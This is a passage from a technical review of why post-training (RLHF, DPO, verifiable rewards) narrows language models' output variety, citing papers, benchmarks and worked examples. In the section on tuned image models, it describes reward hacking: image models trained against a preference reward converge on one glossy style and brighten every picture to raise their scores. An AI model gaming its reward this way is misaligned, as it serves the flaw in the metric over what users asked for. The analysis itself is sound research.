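$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The bracket contains an output's reward minus a charge that grows as the model makes the output more common than it was in the reference. If an output has become rarer, the charge turns into a credit. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the model can raise one only by lowering others, and at the optimum no such exchange brings any gain. Setting the derivative to zero under that constraint shows that the bracket must then have the same value for every output. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

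$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each output's new probability is its old one multiplied by an exponential of its reward. In theory, DPO has the same optimum.

Only differences in reward matter, so we can first subtract 1.0 from every score. With $\beta = 0.1$, we then multiply the keepers' share of 0.5 by $e^0 = 1$, the painters' 0.3 by $e^1 = 2.72$ and the child's 0.2 by $e^{-1} = 0.37$. The products are 0.5, 0.815 and 0.074, and dividing by their sum gives shares of 36%, 59% and 5%. As a check, the bracket equals $1.1 - 0.067 = 1.033$ for the painter stories and $1.0 + 0.033 = 1.033$ for the keeper stories.

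The table shows the optimum for other values. Its last column gives the Vendi score, on the same simplifying assumption as before.

| Penalty | Keepers | Painters | Child | Average reward | Effective kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.01 | 2.8 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 49% | 33% | 18% | 1.01 | 2.8 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 36% | 59% | 5% | 1.05 | 2.3 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 1% | 99% | 0.003% | 1.10 | 1.06 |

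In the last row, the model has lost nearly all its variety and gained 0.09 in reward. This still raises the training objective, because the penalty for moving so far from the reference is only 0.023 when $\beta$ is 0.02. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty would be 0.114, which is more than the gain in reward.

The preference behind this shift is tiny. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that judges choose the painter story over the keeper story 52.5% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the ratio between the two kinds by the judges' odds, 1.1 to 1. At $\beta = 0.02$, it multiplies the ratio by those odds fifty times. A kind of output that judges prefer slightly but consistently can therefore become nearly all of what the model writes.

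Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the updated belief. They argue that the penalty preserves the original model's fluency and diversity. Without it, they say, reward maximisation degenerates, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well.

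### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to catch them. The first model needs to keep finding new kinds of fault, and they conclude that it "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". Their proof is that training multiplies the reference's probabilities by an exponential, which is always positive, so any output with a positive probability under the reference keeps one.

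GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They say that with the settings developers commonly choose, the objective is non-diverse "by construction", so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would still produce a narrow model.

The two sides mean different things by collapse. Juneja and colleagues ask whether every output keeps some probability, while GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all the high-reward outputs keep a high probability. In the last row of the table, the child stories have a probability of about one in 33,000, which satisfies the theorem. The second definition is the useful one for a user, because someone who asked for ten stories would still get ten painter stories about nine times out of ten.

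The theorem's practical value depends on the size of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues take 0.001 as a common value. At that setting, an output whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that the reference model rated equally probable. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the penalty weakens. They set $\beta$ to 0.01, add an equally weighted bonus for randomness, and use rewards of −1, 0 and 1. Taken at face value, those settings make an output about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely as one that the reference model rated equally probable but whose expected reward is lower by 1.

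When two outputs earn the same reward, the exponentials cancel and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference favoured one of two correct answers by 15 to 1, and training left that ratio unchanged. No choice of $\beta$ helps the rarer answer, because $\beta$ has no effect on outputs with equal rewards. A rare output can overtake a common one only by scoring higher, and the two draw level when

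$$r(y_2) - r(y_1) = \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\right]$$

For the keepers and painters, this happens at $\beta \approx 0.196$. Above that value, the keepers' head start outweighs the painters' extra reward, and below it the reverse is true. The two kinds are about equally common near the crossing point, but a developer would have to find a different point for every pair of outputs.

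Some developers reverse the penalty and use $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ because, by a common rule of thumb, this direction makes a model cover everything the reference covers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the lighthouse stories, $\beta = 0.02$ gives 9% keeper, 89% painter and 2% child stories. This is less concentrated than the 1%, 99% and almost 0% under the original penalty, but at $\beta = 0.001$ painter stories still make up over 99%.

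### Changing the reward to keep several winners

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy follows from the condition for drawing level. They set a threshold for a good output and choose an anchor $z$, the good output that the reference model finds most probable. Every good output then gets a new reward,

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

and the rest keep their old ones. The bonus exactly offsets the head start that common outputs have. With a threshold of 1.0 and $\beta = 0.02$, the anchor is the keeper kind and the painters' reward drops from 1.1 to 1.01. The optimum is then almost exactly half keepers and half painters, with 0.1% left for the child.

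The drawback is that the method no longer distinguishes good from very good. The painter stories scored higher, but that difference does not affect the new reward once both kinds of story pass the threshold. The new reward also favours any improbable text that the reward model still accepts, whether it is improbable because of an unusual plot or unusual spelling.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to produce either a 1 or a 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the training runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the model already preferred before training. With the adjusted reward, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. By the formula, equal rewards should leave the original ratio unchanged, so the collapse must have another cause, which the next part discusses.

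They also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on ordinary chat requests and tested it on creative questions. With one version of the adjusted reward, the model gave an average of 4.62 distinct answers per question, against 3.96 with GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. A separate reward model also scored its answers higher, at 1.60 against 1.32. But semantic diversity was 0.193 for both, down from 0.220 before training. The method seems to have increased the number of distinct answers without making them differ more in meaning.

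*SAGE*, a method from ICML 2026, instead reshapes the reference during training, using signals such as the model's uncertainty. It does this because a KL penalty can tie a model to the ways of reasoning it already uses most.

### How training picks a winner among equals

The formula describes the result of perfect optimisation, but real training takes many small steps and may not reach it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers the usual form of verifiable reward, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that gives all the correct answers in turn, so infinitely many models are tied for best. Which of them training reaches depends on the steps it takes.

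Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out that route for an idealised learner. It chooses among a fixed set of outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ and follows the gradient of the average reward in tiny steps. Let the advantage $a_i$ be an outcome's reward minus the learner's current average. Then the ratio between any two outcomes changes at the rate

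$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Maximising a reward narrows what a model produces because training can reinforce an output only when the model produces it. A common output therefore gets more reinforcement than a rare one that is just as good. This makes the common output more common still, so it is reinforced even more.

Suppose 40% of a model's stories are about keepers and 30% are about painters, and both kinds earn a reward of 1. The other 30% contain a storm, which the request forbade, and earn nothing. The average reward is 0.7, so both acceptable kinds have an advantage of 0.3. Training pushes each kind up in proportion to its share of the stories times its advantage, which is $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ for keepers and 0.09 for painters. Under these equations, by the time only 1% of the stories contain a storm, about 71% are about keepers and 28% are about painters.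 Keepers have gone from 57% of the acceptable stories to 72%, although both kinds earn the same reward.

This drift happens only while some stories fail, because if every story earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. The drift slows as the storms become rare, so among equally good stories it is much more gradual than the exponential collapse that a difference in reward produces. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that a KL penalty doesn't change the equation, but that is true only when the average reward is the whole objective. Adding the penalty changes the optimum, and by the earlier formula, equally good outputs keep their original proportions there. Sinha and colleagues later say, more reasonably, that the penalty opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

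d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, test this winner-take-all account on real language models. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Their tasks, such as colouring a graph or writing a short program, have several correct solutions, and the checking program also identifies which one the model found. They measure variety as the probability that two correct answers differ, which is one minus the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues use. Training a model with 3 billion weights reduced this in 14 of 15 comparisons, across three algorithms and five kinds of task. On the programming tasks, the model had solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one of the algorithms it did so for as few as 22.

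They also explain why a lost solution rarely comes back. If a model gives a solution 1% of the time and training draws 16 answers to a problem, the solution has only about a 15% chance of appearing. The expected training update that would restore it shrinks toward zero as its probability does.

Their fix is to keep one example of every correct solution the model has found and to train on all of them equally often. They also tried replaying each solution in proportion to how often the model had found it. On the graph problems, equal replay recovered roughly 0.6 more solutions per problem than proportional replay, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 6.6 percentage points higher. Both versions used the same stored examples, so the comparison isolates fairly well the effect of training on rare solutions as often as common ones. However, replay can only preserve solutions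 the model has already found.

### Paying rare outputs more

Sinha and colleagues correct the same imbalance by changing the reward itself. They divide each output's reward by its current probability, which they estimate from a batch of answers. If 12 of 16 stories are about keepers, 4 are about painters, and every story has a reward of 1, each keeper story gets $1/0.75 = 1.33$ and each painter story gets $1/0.25 = 4$. Both kinds then receive 16 in total. In the idealised model, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two equally good kinds of story end up equally common, whatever their starting probabilities.

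They tested this on a grid where the learner moves step by step and collects a reward where it stops. In the two-dimensional version, with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version covered all four. The corrected version's distance from the target distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

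The method suits right-or-wrong rewards better than scores from a reward model. Scores of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 would give the three kinds of lighthouse story shares of 33, 37 and 30%. But a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so adding 10 to every score would make the three shares almost equal without changing the judges' predicted choices. Shares in proportion to reward can also give too much weight to mediocre work. There are far more ways to write a dull story than a good one, so if each text counts as a separate outcome, the many texts that get half the top reward could easily have a larger combined share than the few that get all of it.

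Counting repeated outputs is also a problem for stories, because a model almost never writes the same story twice. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each reward by a measure of how many similar outputs are in the batch, using the distance between embeddings to judge similarity. In a test with four equally high reward peaks, GRPO ended with all its probability on one peak, while the corrected version put between 24 and 26% on each. The corrected version's average reward was lower, at 4.59 against 6.96, because GRPO had also concentrated its outputs tightly around the top of its peak. Anyone choosing such a method has to decide how much quality to give up for the extra variety.

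### When the model can't represent the ideal

Right-or-wrong rewards seem to avoid this narrowing when training includes a KL penalty. Dymetman proves that as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones in their original proportions, which the paper calls the filtered model. Sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers would produce the same outputs without training. The filtered model is varied if the base model often produces several different correct solutions. But if the base model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as the next, so does the filtered model, and GX-Chen and colleagues would count that as collapse.

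The formula also shows why one value of $\beta$ can suit one model and not another. To make 90% of answers correct, $\beta$ should be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. With $\beta$ at 0.001, practically no answers would be wrong. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a success rate and calculate $\beta$ from it.

All this assumes that the model can represent the filtered distribution, which it may not be able to do. Dymetman gives an example using sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its last symbol matches its first. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model can see only the previous symbol, so it can't check the first when it writes the third. Its safest strategy is to repeat one symbol throughout.

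The filtered model's effective number of sequences is about seven. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous symbol. At $\beta = 0.1$ it puts 97% on 000 alone, and at 0.05 more than 99%. A weaker penalty was supposed to bring the model closer to the filtered distribution, but here the model ends up far from it.

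A model with the same short memory could have stayed closer to the filtered distribution, but it would have been less accurate. When Dymetman fitted the model directly to the filtered distribution, using one standard measure of distance, it was right only 39% of the time, barely better than the base model's 35%. When a model can't be both varied and reliable, a reward for correctness pushes it towards reliability. Dymetman predicts, qualitatively, that this extends to large language models, which remember far more than one symbol. Even so, for some simple checks, no model that writes one token after another can match the filtered distribution.

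More memory didn't fully solve the problem, even in the toy example. A model that could see all the previous symbols, and so could represent the filtered distribution exactly, still collapsed when it was trained straight from the base model with a very weak penalty. The early push towards correct answers was so strong that the model settled on one before it could spread probability across the others. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse.

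D'Aliberti and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a small language model with half a billion weights. A stronger KL penalty preserved more of the model's original variety but made it less accurate. Averaged over three kinds of task, replaying stored solutions gave better accuracy than the penalty for the same variety. But the penalty did better on two of the three, programming and a constrained-choice task about ingredients, where the base model's answers were already varied.

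## What do human preference ratings reward in creative work?

If raters slightly prefer a trait, training a model to maximise reward can make that trait appear in nearly everything it writes. For creative work, the ratings usually come from people who compare two texts at a time.

### How a rater judges a story

To collect a preference pair, a developer sends one story request to a model twice, or to two different models, and shows both stories to a rater, who picks the better one. The developer stores the request, the chosen story and the rejected one. Some developers instead have raters score each story separately and form pairs from the scores. In both cases, the reward model learns which story won, but not why or what other stories the generating model would have written.

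Many raters are not writers, and some follow a checklist. For "The Human Skill That Eludes AI" (*The Atlantic*, 17 March 2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun interviewed researchers, authors and data labellers, including a "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with human judgments. Sun recounts in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026) that the job included counting exclamation marks to assess tone and grading fan fiction on its "factuality".

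Counting exclamation marks appeals to a company that manages many raters because any two of them will get the same number. But if the keeper in one lighthouse story shouts a warning to a ship and nobody in the other story raises their voice, a rule against exclamation marks could make the duller story win. The preference pair doesn't record the rule, so training would then teach the reward model that quiet stories are better. RM Compare's *The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI* (2026) quotes a passage of the *Atlantic* essay in which Sun describes the models this process produces as "rule-following teacher's pets".

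Sun thinks better instructions could solve this part of the problem. In a 2023 study that Sun describes, literary agents, professors and creative-writing students drew up 14 criteria for short stories, such as whether a story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate. Experts who applied the criteria largely agreed, even about originality. Sun expects two other obstacles to last longer, namely that good writing is not a business priority for AI companies and that it depends on life experience.

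RM Compare, which sells software for comparing students' work, distrusts all criteria because they favour whatever is easy to describe and count. It wants expert judges to compare whole pieces and choose the better one, without sub-scores. The two proposals differ on checklists, but both rely on experts, and in the author experiment experts and general readers disagreed about which side wrote better.

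### Why familiar text wins

A careful rater with no checklist may still prefer familiar work. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They draw on psychological findings that people come to like what they encounter often, judge easy-to-read text to be truer and better, and question information less when it fits their expectations. A story about an old keeper's last night before automation is easy to follow because most readers already know how it goes.

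In simplified notation, Zhang and colleagues give an answer $y$ the reward

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The first term, $u(y)$, is how good the answer really is. The second is larger for answers that the reference model finds more probable, which serves as a measure of how typical they are, and $\alpha$ sets how much typicality counts. Their full version also has a noise term, which depends only on the request and so cancels when two answers to it compete. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

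$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,u(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Without the bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and equally good outputs keep the proportions they had in the reference model. With it, $\gamma$ is above 1 and common outputs gain on rare ones. For example, if 50% of a reference model's stories are about keepers, 30% about painters and 20% about a child, and all are equally good, a $\gamma$ of 2 changes the shares to 66%, 24% and 11%. Creative requests often have many equally good responses, and the bias shifts the model toward the most typical of them.

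To test whether raters favor more probable answers, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and used two base models to calculate how probable each answer was. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other. An answer one standard deviation more probable than its rival wins about 59% of the time.

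In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one roughly 54 to 62% of the time. GPT-4 was the judge in one of those datasets and another mixed its sources, so this result only partly reflects human taste.

The HelpSteer test also has a weakness, because two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness. A clear answer may well be more probable and more helpful, so some of what Zhang and colleagues measured could be raters recognising good writing.

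It is also hard to tell from these estimates how much the bias matters in training. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula for $\gamma$ uses the log-probability of the whole text. For stories of 300 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 must therefore be divided by 300, giving 0.0019. If $\beta$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is then 1.02 and the bias hardly matters, but $\gamma$ rises to 2.9 if $\beta$ is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues take as a common value. The calculation also assumes that the base model is the reference, whereas RLHF normally starts from a model already trained with SFT.

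Findings on more recent models complicate the view that training on ratings simply makes text more familiar, since familiar text should be easy to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports that, compared with paraphrases, frontier models in conversation overuse rare word sequences and several constructions known to slow readers down. These include verbs made from nouns and relative clauses that leave out "that", as in "the lamp the keeper lit". The effects were smaller in essays and differed between models.

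Both findings can be true if typicality matters more for what a story is about than for how it is worded. Olmo 3's stories fit this pattern, becoming more varied in wording and less varied in meaning during post-training. Optimisation may also exaggerate a mild preference until the result is no longer typical of anyone's writing. *Model Style Is So Cringe* describes Tom Juzek and Zina Ward's argument that raters slightly favour words that signal authority, and that alignment training rewards these words strongly enough for models to overuse them.

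### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is a prompting method that needs no training. The user asks for five stories about a bear instead of one, each with its probability, and tells the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. In one variant, the user asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10.

The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives its most likely response to any request. If asked for one story, it writes the most typical one, but if asked for five different stories, it writes a list, which has to contain some variety. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the request also asks for each story's probability, the most likely response can describe the whole distribution the model learned in pretraining. Their proof shows that a response could contain the right probabilities, but only experiments can show whether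 a real model supplies them.

They checked this with US states. When they asked for one state at a time, models kept answering California or Texas. The probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 stated for all 50, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that these checks covered closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages. The number a model states for a story can't be a literal probability. If a model gave every token of a 300-token story a probability of 0.5, the whole story would have a probability of about $10^{-90}$. A stated 0.08 can at best mean that this sort of story is fairly uncommon.

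Even so, Verbalized Sampling clearly changes the output. When asked for a story that begins "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses behind the turntables. A plain request for a joke about cars produced the same pun about a flat tyre all five times.

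In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling increased semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a plain request. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with 30 raters and 90 pairs per task.

| Task | One at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
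| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the gain for jokes but had almost no effect on stories, which improved only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

The gains from Verbalized Sampling were larger for larger models. As judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the standard version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less so in the larger models, where a version that told the model to think step by step before writing raised quality. Writing five stories to use one also takes more time and computation. The prompt recovers only some of the diversity that training removed. On a Tülu 3 model after DPO, poems written with Verbalized Sampling had about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with about a quarter for a plain request.

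Later work questions whether the probabilities are needed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers in one list, using simple questions that have many valid answers. Asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8% on coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Most of the difference came from the placement of the instruction. The original prompt puts it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and the plain request scored 76.3% when moved there. The probabilities therefore made little difference on these questions when both instructions were in the same place. The answers were short, like the jokes, so the result may not extend to stories.

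Other work supports the idea that models can describe a distribution they fail to produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), for example, a model asked for a digit gave 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared models' answers with those of real people on nine tasks and found that a distribution stated in a single reply tended to be more accurate than one built from many separate replies. Models specialised in predicting human behaviour tended to be the exception. Centaur-70B, for instance, ranked second when sampled repeatedly and last when it stated the distribution.

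Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can also be combined with methods that do. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes restoring some layers of a post-trained model to their pretrained weights. On open-ended questions, combining this with the Verbalized Sampling prompt gave more varied answers than the prompt alone, and precision stayed high.

### Taste and error detection

A reward model might also miss taste altogether and learn mainly to spot mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, from advertising copy to poetry. In each pair, people preferred one text although neither had obvious errors.

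To build the benchmark, the researchers had 20 language models answer each writing request five times. They discarded about 15% of the answers, which had serious grammatical mistakes or factual inconsistencies or ignored the request. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers included a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least a point and the lengths were not too far apart.

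The researchers then measured how often models picked the text that the annotators preferred, where random guessing would be right half the time. Four standard reward models, which score a text directly, averaged 52.7%. Fourteen general language models, prompted to choose the better text by its creativity, style and emotional resonance, averaged 53.9%. The best result was 81.8%, from a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

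| Reward model | Chinese pairs | English pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard models, range | 51.2–55.6% | 46.8–62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reasons first) | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reasons first) | 62.6% | 62.5% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reasons first) | 73.3% | 81.8% |

The researchers conclude that preference training teaches models to detect objective errors, and that judging taste may require explicit reasoning. The first conclusion has fair support. Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, a test where the worse answer is usually wrong or unsafe, or doesn't follow the instructions. If most training pairs contain such a difference, a model can lower its loss substantially without learning anything about style.

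The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker. The 81.8% is one model's score in one language, and the three reasoning models average about 65% across both languages. The general language models that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than the other general models. Something else about the winning model, perhaps its training data, must account for much of its lead.

The figures for standard models also need care. Two of the four have identical English averages and identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out both raises the average for standard models only to 54.7%. One of the four was built to judge mathematics, but another reached 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, far above chance, so this type of model can learn something about taste.

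Length may also have helped some models identify the preferred text. The preferred English texts varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones, so many pairs can't have been close in length.

A reward model that predicts human taste only about as well as chance still affects what a language model writes. It gives different scores to two error-free stories about a lighthouse, and training with a weak KL penalty will push the language model toward the kind of story that scores higher, even if the difference reflects only a quirk of the reward model.

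### The glossy look of tuned image models

These quirks are easier to see in pictures. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* compares "the Midjourney look", named after a popular image generator, to the sameness of chatbot prose, and attributes the loss of variety in both to post-training.

In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (CVPR 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues study diffusion models trained to score well on a reward model of human preferences. As the scores rise, the images converge on a single style or become overexposed. They call this preference mode collapse and built a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it. They regard it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward.

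One explanation is that training exaggerates the reward model's biases. If people slightly preferred the brighter of two pictures of a lighthouse, the reward model would learn to score brighter pictures slightly higher. The image model could then raise its score on every request by making the picture brighter, whether the request was for a sunny harbour or a storm at midnight. Each picture would score a little higher, but the set would no longer include night scenes.

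The proposed correction, D²-Align, keeps the reward model's weights fixed. It first learns a direction in the reward model's embedding space that offsets the bias, then applies this correction to the reward while the image model trains. Chen and colleagues report that this preserves diversity and matches human preferences better than earlier methods, by measures of both quality and variety. If a model can become both more varied and better liked, some of the sameness came from errors in the reward rather than from people's preferences.

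### Preferred one at a time

One argument for ratings is that readers often prefer the writing they produce. Hindustan Times' *AI often makes writing worse. (Even if it makes it better)* describes a blind test at Villanova University in which readers rated a short story by an AI "higher quality and more absorbing" than one by a person. One story of each kind is too few to show who writes better, but general readers in the larger contests also tended to prefer the AI's writing. Raters who choose the smooth, familiar story may be reporting what most people enjoy, and a developer who overruled them would be imposing a minority's taste on everyone else.

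Ratings can be accurate about each story and still miss a loss of variety across stories. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but also made the stories more alike. If ten people each ask for a lighthouse story and each get a good one about a keeper's last night, all ten may be satisfied, but an editor who wanted to put the stories in one anthology would not be. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would reproduce the raters' typicality bias.

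The loss appears in individual works as well as in sets. Expert readers objected to prompted models' prose in single excerpts, and the poetry contests showed that people can recognise a poem's originality and still not choose it.

People can also notice sameness when asked about it. Raters in Zhang and colleagues' study gave jokes written one at a time a diversity score of 1.83 out of 4, close to "somewhat similar". In an ordinary preference comparison, raters only choose the better answer, so they cannot record that two stories are nearly identical.

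## At which stage of training is variety lost, and what causes the loss?

In the early years of chatbots, researchers who noticed the loss of variety mostly blamed RLHF. Much of the evidence came from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues' *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both versions. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to the more varied SFT version, made the summaries even more alike.

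The experiment did not measure the base model's variety, so it could show that RLHF removed variety that SFT had left, but not how much SFT had already removed. The result also came only from summaries. On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference between the SFT and RLHF versions, which they attributed to using measures designed for short texts.

Later studies included the base model and disagreed about which stage reduces variety. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared stories written by OLMo and OLMo 2, the predecessors of Olmo 3, at successive stages of training. Each prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human story, because base models otherwise drift off task. Variety fell after SFT and again after DPO, which had the stronger effect, especially on how much of the range of human stories the models covered. Training with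 verifiable rewards changed little.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared three versions of the model Zephyr by sorting ten answers to each of 200 questions into groups of similar answers. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 in the base model to 8.63 after SFT and 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages reduced variety by about the same amount. The paper still calls complete collapse, where all ten answers fall into one group, mainly a DPO phenomenon, but that claim rests on very few cases, 3 questions after SFT and 8 after DPO.

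### One base model, three ways of training it

In the most detailed comparison, Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, contested questions and stories. All 13 versions had 7 billion weights and came from the same base model.

The versions belong to three lines. In the Think line, SFT used about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, all from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and continued training on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without written-out reasoning. Both lines then went through DPO and training with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero line went straight from pretraining to training with verifiable rewards.

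The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The first Instruct figure reflects a gain in diversity. This line began with a model that had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and its own SFT stage raised that to 62%. SFT can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. DPO then removed most of what the model had regained, and the two lines ended with almost the same diversity.

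### Why the same method costs different amounts

If two related models wrote every SFT example and both usually write lighthouse stories about keepers, a model that imitates them well will do the same. Karouzos and colleagues think this is why the Think line lost so much variety, and they advise developers who value it to collect answers from many different models.

How much variety DPO removes depends on how much is left after SFT. If a model writes almost nothing but keeper stories, both stories in a preference pair will probably be about keepers, and favouring one over the other takes no probability from stories about painters or children. If the model still writes all three kinds, some pairs will set a keeper story against a painter story, and a slight but steady preference for keepers will push the painters out. This would explain why the Instruct line lost 23 points during DPO and the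 Think line only 4.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's functional diversity did not collapse under further preference training and sometimes rose. Functional diversity is a count of answers that differ in ways relevant to the task. Meta had already post-trained the model, so it may have had little variety left to lose.

This explanation is an interpretation, because the Think and Instruct lines differ in more than the breadth of their data. The Instruct model went through an extra round of SFT, and nobody knows how it would have turned out if it had started from the base model. Karouzos and colleagues therefore say that the stage at which variety is lost "co-varies" with the data.

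The RL-Zero models seem to contradict the argument that maximising a reward narrows a model, especially since they were trained without a KL penalty. But their rewards covered tasks such as mathematics, code and following explicit constraints, so they did not favour one kind of story. Some of these models also changed rather little. The base model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, the RL-Zero versions between 50% and 61%, and the final Think model 93%.

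Light training can't be the whole reason, though. One RL-Zero version trained for longer on code, and the share of exercises it solved in one programming test rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its stories were still about as varied as the base model's, with a semantic diversity of 0.539 against 0.540.

### When stories became alike

Stories lost most of their variety during SFT in both lines. The next table shows how much of the fall in their Vendi score, from 6.9 to 2.6, happened at each stage, along with each version's win rate against the base model.

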